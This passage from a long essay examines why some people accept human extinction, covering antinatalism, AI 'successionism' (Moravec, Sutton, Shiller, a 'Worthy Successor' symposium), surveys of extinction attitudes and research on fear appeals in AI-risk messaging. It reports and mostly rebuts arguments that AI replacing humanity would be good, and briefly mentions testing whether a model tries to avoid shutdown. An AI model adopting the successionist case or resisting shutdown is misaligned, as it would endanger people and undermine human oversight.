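Another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, pointed out that people may find their own deaths bearable partly because others will carry on. He asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. He expected most people to be deeply upset by this and to see less point in things like cancer research. If he is right, people who take comfort in the thought that "everyone dies anyway" are relying partly on others outliving them, which extinction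 would prevent.

David Benatar defends the argument from suffering more carefully in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He starts from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. When someone never exists, he argues, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. In support, he notes that we feel bound not to create a child who would live in agony, but don't feel bound to create a happy one. On this view, never existing has an advantage and no drawback, so he concludes that people should stop having children.

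Critics reply that Benatar treats absent pain and absent pleasure inconsistently. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit from it, then the absence of pleasure can be bad when nobody exists to be deprived of it. The asymmetry also implies that a person who lives eighty happy years and suffers only a single pinprick would have been better off never existing. Benatar accepts this, but many readers think it suggests that a premise is wrong.

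Even if David Benatar is right that being born is a harm, his argument doesn't justify killing people. He distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which people stop reproducing, from "killing-extinction", which he thinks is wrong. Some of his nineteenth-century predecessors went further. Eduard von Hartmann wanted humanity to keep developing science until it found a way to end all life in the universe, but he never explained how this could be done.

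A simpler version of the argument relies on how badly life goes for many people, who suffer from hunger, slavery or depression. These conditions can improve. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before they were five, compared with fewer than one in twenty today. Someone who accepts extinction because of suffering has at least as good a reason to reduce that suffering.

### A worthy successor

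Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would replace humanity long before AI looked dangerous. Torres's Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" before proposing ways to speed up the change. He wasn't alarmed that future machines would take over, because he regarded them as "mind children," a stronger form of ourselves.

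Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, reaches a similar conclusion from predictions about power. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports four premises he set out at a conference in Shanghai: the world has no consensus on how things should go, people will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass present human intelligence, and power will flow to the most intelligent agents. He has said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

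Even if all four premises are true, they show only that AI will end up with the power, not that this would be good or that we should hasten it. Sutton also recommends "decentralized cooperation", which he thinks could help both AI and people flourish. He seems willing to accept humanity's disappearance more than he hopes for it, and his critics sometimes fail to distinguish the two.

The evidence about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is weaker still. It comes from Elon Musk's testimony in April 2026 in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. According to *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans,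 and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

Musk was recalling a private argument from about 2015, in a case where it helped him to appear as humanity's defender. The physicist Max Tegmark summarized Page's side of the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), describing digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Writers often attribute those words to Page himself. In Tegmark's summary, Page also held that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Someone could believe that and still expect humans to survive and enjoy the good outcome.

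Others have stated the extreme view more openly. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the journalist that he was fine with humans not surviving at all. He said the human spirit would live on because the AIs had learned from human writing, though that would not keep any people alive.

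The philosopher Derek Shiller has made the clearest argument for this view. He argues that if we could make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Suppose the Earth can support either eight billion people whose lives are each worth 5 on some scale of wellbeing, or eight billion artificial creatures whose lives are each worth 10. Replacing the people would raise total wellbeing from 40 billion to 80 billion.

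The sum holds only if the creatures have experiences, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI does. If the chance is 40%, the expected total after the replacement is 0.4 × 80 billion, or 32 billion, which is less than the people had. At any chance below one half, the replacement lowers the expected total, even without counting the harm of getting rid of the people. Bostrom described the worst result as a Disneyland without children, a civilisation full of marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

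It is also unclear why anyone would have to be replaced. A superintelligence able to spread through the galaxy could leave the Earth to its inhabitants while giving up very little. If it killed them anyway, that would be strong evidence that it was not morally superior, so a violent takeover would tend to disqualify it as a worthy successor. Shiller's argument avoids this problem because it has people arrange their own extinction, but the warnings are about an AI that acts without human consent.

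Vox instead replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This explains why we may fight for our survival, but a successionist can answer that the AIs' lives would be valuable to the AIs. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit makes the more useful point that successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might be desirable one day, then act as though they had shown that the handover we are likely to get would be good. The possibility that a wiser humanity might choose a successor after centuries of thought doesn't support handing over to whatever AI a company builds first.

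Different meanings of the word "humanity" can also obscure disagreements about succession. Bostrom has used it to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and in that sense humanity might survive even if an AI killed every human being. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction when only one of them cares whether any humans are left.

### A promised end

Some believers expect the end of the world to be good. The Book of Revelation promises a new heaven and a new earth, where God will wipe away every tear and there will be no more death. Billet and colleagues found that Americans who expected the end to be ultimately good tolerated more risk.

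In Revelation, the dead rise and the saved live on, so the end it promises is not human extinction. A Christian who accepts that promise has no reason to think that an AI catastrophe is the event it describes, and according to the Gospel of Matthew nobody knows the day or the hour. In Jewish tradition, Rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai taught that someone holding a sapling when told that the Messiah has come should plant it first and then go out to greet him. A saying attributed to Muhammad likewise advises anyone holding a palm shoot when the last hour arrives to plant it.

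### What most people think

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilisation might last for billions of years. He predicted that most people would disagree.

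In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction as part of a project with about 2,500 participants. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the middle figure from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. People who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

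Parfit was right about most people. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second difference. The researchers had randomly given other participants altered versions of the question, and these got very different answers:

| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
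| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions tested whether people were thinking mainly about the victims. When the catastrophe involved fewer human deaths, more people noticed what was special about losing the whole species, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Simply reminding people that humanity could recover from the second outcome but not the third doubled the share in both countries. Describing a future without wars, crime or sadness raised it further. People given that version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the happy future may not explain the whole increase.

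In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post on the study, Schubert concluded that people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most have never thought much about it. Participants who work to prevent such catastrophes had more stable views, and 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version found extinction uniquely bad.

The people who did not find extinction uniquely bad were not indifferent to it. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who judges by the number of deaths should consider the first greater. Torres holds this view, called the equivalence view, and still wants to prevent extinction.

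The study did not put its second question to participants who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, though they may be the most informative about acceptance of extinction. In the basic version, they made up 17% of the British adults and about a third of a sample of Oxford students (34 of 99). Some had probably misread the instructions, but others may have thought that everyone dying would be better than a ruined world with a fifth of the people left, or better than no catastrophe at all.

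Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51). So people who accept extinction may often do so because they expect human life to go badly, rather than because they hold an unusual moral view. If so, evidence that life is likely to improve might change their minds.

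*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, reports five studies involving 2,147 people in the United States and China. Three surveys asked whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Across these surveys, 66% to 70% of people said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said good. The samples were small, and the "good" answers came from about 42 people.

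The group in the middle is much larger, but some of its members were not very committed. In the 2024 survey, 166 of 251 people chose "bad". The same people then rated how bad extinction would be from 1 to 7, and 185 gave a score above the midpoint. At least 19 people therefore declined to call extinction bad and moments later rated it as fairly bad or worse. The scale had no option for "good", which may have influenced their answers, but people with settled views would not be swayed so easily.

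People who call extinction bad don't necessarily put preventing it first. In the first American survey, respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but they said the chance would have to be 30% (again the median) for prevention to become society's very highest priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. When asked about prevention in isolation, 63% of the Americans agreed that it should be the highest priority. But when a later sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

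The gap between 5% and 30% could suggest that people are willing to accept a large risk of extinction. They might also doubt that spending more would help much, although 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. And many people think a government's first duty is to those who are suffering now, a defensible view about priorities that people can hold without finding extinction tolerable.

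Coleman and colleagues tried to close the gap in two experiments. In the first, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then the same question about the whole world. Considering the city beforehand lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how people divided resources between extinction and other problems. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. Their priorities stayed the same, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

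The researchers suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group in the first experiment averaged +0.54. Two months later, the untreated group in the second averaged −0.68. The groups were made up of different people, who had answered slightly different questions beforehand. Still, their averages differed by more than a point, while neither lesson moved the average even a tenth of a point more than chance would explain.

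These surveys all predate the warnings of September 2026, and none asked specifically about extinction by AI. Someone who is neutral about humanity gradually dying out might feel differently about a company causing its extinction.

### Conviction or coping

Meindertsma regards the successor view as a way of coping with fear. Kulveit has developed this idea further, arguing that AI developers who know the warning often protect their self-respect by deciding that the risk is low or that worse people would build AI anyway. Less often, they decide that replacing humanity would be noble, which lets them see themselves as heroes rather than villains. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) traces what it calls "doomer accelerationism" to a crisis of faith in humanism. If AI will eventually do everything better than people, those who have always thought that human abilities make life matter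 no longer know what people are for.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest in people who are close to AI development and in years when powerful AI seems near. The explanation fits someone who was frightened by GPT-4 and became a successionist a few months later. It fits Moravec poorly, because he was cheerful about the end of humanity in 1989, when robots could barely cross a room and there was little to fear. To tell the two kinds of case apart, an interviewer would have to find out whether the person became afraid before or after adopting the philosophy.

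Kulveit also says openly that successionism is false and dangerous. Critics who are sure of that will naturally look for a psychological cause, but treating such a cause as a refutation would be the genetic fallacy again. A belief can also be both comforting and sincere, as many religious people would say of their own beliefs.

Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that people who would never dream of hurting a child will hear about a risk of extinction and casually say that maybe the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He thought they had stopped picturing actual children, as had people who can calmly discuss the death of everyone but not the destruction of Paris.

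The way people respond to large numbers may explain part of this. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and base their answer on that image regardless of the number of birds. If eight billion deaths produce no stronger feeling than one, a person can talk about them calmly.

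But this insensitivity can only explain why people care too little about the number of victims. Nobody in the experiment said that the birds deserved to drown. Someone who says "maybe we deserve it" must have another motive as well, such as guilt about the environment, dislike of other people, or a wish to sound worldly.

A small number of people seem to want destruction. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux measure the "need for chaos" by asking people how much they agree that, for example, society should be burned to the ground. Another statement describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. People who score high tend to want status and to feel that society has denied it to them, and they are more willing to share hostile political rumours, whichever side the rumours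 hurt. In later surveys in four English-speaking countries, Arceneaux and colleagues found that some of these people want to rebuild society, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

The need for chaos better explains why someone would want society to collapse than why they would want humanity to end. The imagined disaster leaves survivors, and the person imagining it presumably expects to be one of them. Extinction would not raise anyone's status. People who enjoy destruction for its own sake might welcome extinction, but researchers have apparently not tested whether people with a high need for chaos are the ones who call it good.

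They also don't seem to have tested whether people still accept extinction when they think about specific people who would die. An experimenter could ask people whether extinction would be bad, then have half of those who said no write down the first names of five people they love, and the other half the names of five cities. The experimenter would then ask both groups whether it would be acceptable for an AI to kill everyone, including the people on their list or in the cities on it. If far more people changed their answer after naming loved ones than after naming cities, many of them had probably accepted extinction only in the abstract.

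Charity research has produced conflicting results, so it is hard to guess what would happen. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to a starving girl shown with her name and photograph as to a campaign described only with statistics. A 2023 replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman, with about 1,000 participants, found no sign of the effect. Even if naming a stranger may have very little effect, naming someone's own daughter is a much stronger prompt.

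If a successionist changed his answer when asked about his own children, that would not prove his first answer wrong. A judge might send a stranger to prison but spare her own son because she loves him, and the prison sentence could still be just. A successionist could likewise attribute his change of answer to love for his children. It would still be useful to know how many successionists keep their view when their own children are named, because those who do are probably convinced of it.

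ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025, plans nationally representative American surveys and experiments on human extinction, including tests of different messages. It could provide a far more reliable estimate of how many people accept extinction than 42 answers can. To be useful for understanding attitudes to AI risk, the surveys would have to state the cause of extinction, since someone who would accept humanity ending because people stopped having children might still object to being killed.

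## How the form of a warning changes the reaction

In the surveys by Schubert and colleagues, a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Some of the alarm, denial and indifference in people's reactions to AI warnings may therefore depend on how the warnings are worded. Campaigners argue mainly about how frightening a warning should be and whether it should mention extinction.

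### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. In some early experiments, more fear made these messages more persuasive, while in others it made them less so. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory called the extended parallel process model to explain both results.

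As Witte explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), a listener first judges the threat: how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become frightened and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. As long as efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, they try to control the danger. At what Witte calls the critical point, the threat begins to seem greater than efficacy, and they try to control their fear instead. They may refuse to think about the danger, deny it, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

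Suppose two neighbours go to the same talk about AI catastrophe, which ends by asking everyone to write to Congress. One is a retired teacher who once helped to stop a highway, and she rates her efficacy at 6 out of 10. The other has never seen a letter change anything and rates hers at 2. Their reactions depend on how threatening the talk makes AI seem:

| Threat, out of 10 | The teacher (efficacy 6) | Her neighbour (efficacy 2) |
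|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forgets about it | Forgets about it |
| 4 | Writes the letter | Changes the subject |
| 8 | Changes the subject | Decides the speaker is selling something |

At a threat of 4, both women may believe the whole talk, but only the teacher writes a letter. If the talk were more frightening, she wouldn't write either, unless the speaker also gave her more reason to think that letters work. A speaker who says that everyone will certainly die raises the threat to its maximum and reduces efficacy to zero.

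These numbers are invented, and the theory doesn't supply real ones. Nobody knows how much confidence it takes to balance a given amount of dread. So when a message fails, a researcher can always say that the threat must have been greater than the efficacy, which makes the critical point hard to test.

Witte also sorted hazards by how much people dread them and how unfamiliar they are. Nuclear accidents and DNA technology were both dreaded and unfamiliar, which she took to mean high threat and low efficacy. Superintelligence surely belongs in the same group. By contrast, radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground and causes lung cancer, caused little alarm. In 1988 American officials urged about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded because they assumed their own homes were safe. The gym trainers who dismissed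 AI may resemble these householders, in which case they had no fear to control.

Her account of people who live near nuclear reactors is less convincing. She lists angry protest alongside denial and avoidance as a way of controlling fear rather than danger. But in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums, and Italy then closed its reactors. People who can't make a reactor safe on their own may still be able to close it by acting together. Nearly everything campaigners ask people to do about AI is collective action of this kind, so a protester outside an AI lab may be controlling the danger even if she is also very frightened.

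### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

People often take Witte's theory to mean that frightening messages do harm if they offer no remedy. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that such messages can backfire. Two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, provide evidence on this question.

Witte and Mike Allen drew on more than a hundred articles for *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). In the French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), they report that stronger fear appeals correlated with attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15) that agreed with the message. The correlation with behaviour means that the strength of the appeal accounted for only about 2% of the variation in what people did. Stronger appeals also produced more defensive reactions (0.20), and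 people who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice (−0.18). The same frightening message can therefore lead some people to act and others to reject the advice.

Strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions, as Witte had predicted. But her critical point also implies that extra threat should persuade people when efficacy is high and put them off when it is low. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction of this kind. Greater threat and greater efficacy each made messages more persuasive, regardless of the level of the other. They cautioned against drawing conclusions from the missing interaction.

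*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, people who received a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in line with its advice than people who received a milder message or none. A randomly chosen person from the fear-appeal group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

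Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when the message told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29) when it did not. Fear appeals without such a statement were therefore weaker but still persuasive, which is good evidence that they don't usually backfire.

It may apply less to AI, because most of the messages were about health. Someone who hears a frightening message about tetanus already knows that a doctor can vaccinate them, even if the message doesn't mention it. Someone who hears that a superintelligence may kill everyone has no such knowledge. Low efficacy can stop a fear appeal from working. In one of the anti-smoking experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, with about 280 people in each half, the fear appeal had a large effect (0.81) when the message conveyed high efficacy, but neither helped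 nor backfired (−0.01) when it conveyed low efficacy.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also did not count defensive reactions such as avoidance, so a message that persuaded ten people and made five stop reading would still look like a success in their averages.

Three of their other results matter for warnings about AI. Messages that stressed only how severe a harm would be had no clear effect on behaviour, but messages that also stressed people's personal risk did. Extinction is an extreme harm, but listeners may not feel personally at risk. Fear appeals also worked about twice as well when they asked for a single action (0.43) as when they asked for repeated ones (0.21), so a campaigner might do better to ask for one letter than for a lifelong commitment. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no clear effect (−0.05), but this estimate comes from only 21 samples, and the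 true effect could be a sizeable gain or loss.

Tannenbaum and colleagues did not confirm the predictions they took from terror management theory about messages that mention death. But one of their comparisons might give campaigners a reason to reconsider opening with "everyone dies". The average effect measured on the same day was 0.16 for messages that used the word "death" and 0.34 for those that didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the two sets of messages came from different experiments on different subjects, so the word may not be the reason for it.

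Who gives the warning can matter as much as whether it includes a remedy. In a 1975 Japanese experiment on syphilis testing, a low-efficacy fear appeal worked when it came from a credible source (0.58) but not when it came from one with little credibility (−0.19). For high-efficacy appeals, the figures were 0.89 and 0.31. Each comparison involved only 76 people, so these are rough estimates. They suggest that Coxon got so much attention in September 2026 partly because he had given up his job at Anthropic, which made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman.

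### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings of extinction can't mobilise the public. In October 2025 they compared such warnings with other messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They then asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and people picked the most and least compelling.

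Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Pollsters call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, many give every message a high mark, and making them choose between messages prevents that. In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this survey appeared about 3,500 times, so one with 600 best picks and 1,300 worst picks would score −0.2.

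Each question in a best-worst survey produces one best and one worst, so the scores must average about zero, and one of the six themes must come last even if all six are powerful. Suppose that in one town a message about jobs would get 30 people in a hundred to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 25. In another town the figures are 3 and 2. The survey could rank extinction last in both towns, although the extinction message works very well in the first and hardly at all in the second. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore claim more than their method can show when they call messages about existential risk "ineffective". To support that claim, they would have needed to compare how many people acted after seeing each message with how many acted in a group that saw none.

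The extinction message's last-place ranking doesn't show denial either. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone could still find a message about jobs more compelling, because they know what they would ask their senator to do about jobs. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible might make the same choice.

The ranking also fits poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' view that extinction warnings fail because they remind people of death, since weapons of mass destruction ranked above inequality and mental health. The researchers attribute this to current worries about global security. They may be right, but that would mean a deadly subject can hold people's attention when it is in the news.

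People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. In Witte's terms, they were controlling the danger, but only the danger to themselves.

### An evening at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard much more than a one-sentence warning. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

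The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. In Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median rose by 20 points when the middle response moved up one band. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stayed in the same band, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

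Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Field's machine-learning experts also hardly changed their minds after reading warnings, though both groups were small. The newcomers started with much the same estimates as everyone else, so having more room to raise them can't alone explain why more of them did.

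If people always defended themselves against the thought of extinction, some of the newcomers should have moved down. But they had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who avoid the subject would have stayed at home. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the rest, the results overstate the effect. Some of those who answered both surveys may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

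Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book it was based on and the study that measured its effect. The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses. An independent team could do better by inviting people at random and surveying them again a month later.

Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Someone who answered 70% might have put the chance much lower if they expected governments to step in. A person could therefore give a high answer and still believe that people can prevent the catastrophe. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

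### Headlines and present harms

Critics often say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

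People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is the strongest evidence so far on how the public reacts to different warnings about AI, because the samples were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. It also shows that even a brief warning of catastrophe can have an effect, which can't be learned from a ranking of messages.

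The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far because the experiments only measured what readers worried about just after seeing some headlines. Many critics have in mind how a parliament divides its time or which research a foundation funds, and the experiments didn't measure either. A minister with one afternoon for AI can't spend it on both extinction and biased hiring software, even if voters worry about both. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

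### Stories about the reader's own life

A campaigner could also try to make a remote danger feel personal. In the experiments on science funding and satellites in *The As-If Machine*, published in October 2026, people used AI software to write short stories about how each risk would affect them. In the science funding stories, a cut in funding for training medical specialists left them waiting 14 months for an appointment. In the satellite stories, a cyberattack disrupted daily life, for example by stopping card payments.

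The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but their effect on policy attitudes differed much more between the two. Compared with a story by an expert, they shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite security but only 0.16 on science funding. The science-funding group's attitudes did not differ significantly from those of people who had used the software to write about something unrelated.

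The researchers suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's views on it depended more on their politics. If the researchers are right, a vivid story about AI would have changed more minds in 2023 than it would now, because President Trump had not yet dismissed the warnings and liberals' and conservatives' views on them had not yet diverged. Such a story might still affect people who have heard little about the subject, as the Harvard talk did.

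The most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Extinction caused by AI would presumably be much harder to make believable. In the science-funding experiment, some people became so absorbed in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy behind it. A mother who has just written about her children's last day might likewise think about them and not about AI regulation. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the feeling of closeness lasted.

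### Belief, closeness, preference and action

The four studies addressed different questions, so their results do not necessarily conflict. None of them measured what people did afterward.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Belief about how likely the catastrophe is | Rose after a talk about extinction, mostly among newcomers |
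| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about different risks | Concern about catastrophe rose, and concern about present harms did not fall |
| *The As-If Machine* | How close a risk felt, and policy attitudes | Closeness rose in both experiments, but attitudes clearly changed in only one (neither was about AI) |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people found most compelling | Existential risk came last of six themes |

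One person could show all of these results. After a talk, she might think extinction is more likely than she did before, and worry about both extinction and her job. She might still say that the jobs message is more likely to make her sign something, and then not sign anything.

Actions are harder to change than attitudes or intentions, and harder to study. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear appeals made no difference. Getting vaccinated is also easier than lobbying a government about AI, and people who do it can be fairly sure that it works.

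Experiments that measure whether people act would need large samples. Suppose 3% of people write to their representative after reading about jobs and 4% after reading about extinction, or the other way round. Researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A survey of 1,063 people could easily miss it, even though choosing the better message would bring a national campaign many thousands more letters.

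### Extinction, or jobs and children

Some people think the danger of extinction is imaginary or remote, so they want campaigners to stop talking about it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reply to someone who calls the danger hypothetical, but not to someone who has looked at the arguments and put the chance at practically zero.

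Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they have tactical objections to talking about it. Politicians are more likely to stand up to an industry on issues that voters rank highly, and voters rank AI low. Voters already care about jobs and children, so campaigners can use those subjects to make AI a bigger issue. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks.

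They admit that this might not happen. A campaign about children could end with parental controls on chatbots, which would calm the public without restricting the development of superintelligence. The industry could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. The problem is probably worse for campaigns about jobs, because a worker who fears losing her job may want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would stop a company from building a superintelligence.

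A campaigner whose main fear is extinction but who talks only about jobs is hiding her main reason for campaigning. If voters found out, they would have good grounds to wonder what else she was hiding, and many people already suspect that those who warn about AI have concealed motives. She can avoid this by starting with jobs, if she believes that danger is real too, and saying openly that she also fears something worse. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction would not make her audience care less about jobs.

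Trippenbach and colleagues correctly wrote in 2025 that three years of extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. In September 2026, however, Coxon's posts drew enormous attention to this danger. Campaigners who prefer to speak plainly about extinction can cite that reaction in their favor. It doesn't prove that their message works better, because Coxon was an insider who had just resigned, the models were far more capable than in 2023, and the public was already worried about AI for other reasons.

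The fear-appeal research suggests that campaigners on both sides should tell people what they can do and why it might work. This is harder for AI than for sunburn, because doctors know that sunscreen works, but nobody knows whether a letter about AI will. A campaigner can't truthfully promise that it will, but she can say that governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, that some of those agreements held, and that a particular bill is coming up for a vote.

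The choice of bill may then matter more than the choice of message. A safety test written for worried parents would check whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. It would check whether the same model tries to avoid being shut down only if someone had asked for that too, and they would have to explain why.

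## What each way of coping does for the person and for action

A way of coping can be good for the person and bad for action, or the reverse. The trainers at Oliver's gym presumably sleep well and do nothing about AI, while Meindertsma cried every few days for two months and now campaigns. A fatalist who lies awake at night may be as miserable as Meindertsma was and still do nothing. Inaction counts against a way of coping only if the danger is real and the person could help reduce it. Someone with good reasons to disbelieve the warning loses nothing by carrying on as usual.

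### Avoidance in the short and the long run

In 1985 the psychologists Jerry Suls and Barbara Fletcher pooled 43 studies that compared avoiding a source of stress, such as pain, surgery or chronic illness, with paying attention to it. *Differential Effects of Avoidant and Attentional Coping Strategies* (Holmes, 1988) reports that neither approach was better overall. Avoiders were better off psychologically for about the first two weeks, but people who paid attention did better after that. Suls and Fletcher suspected that people often lack the resources to face a stress while it is new.

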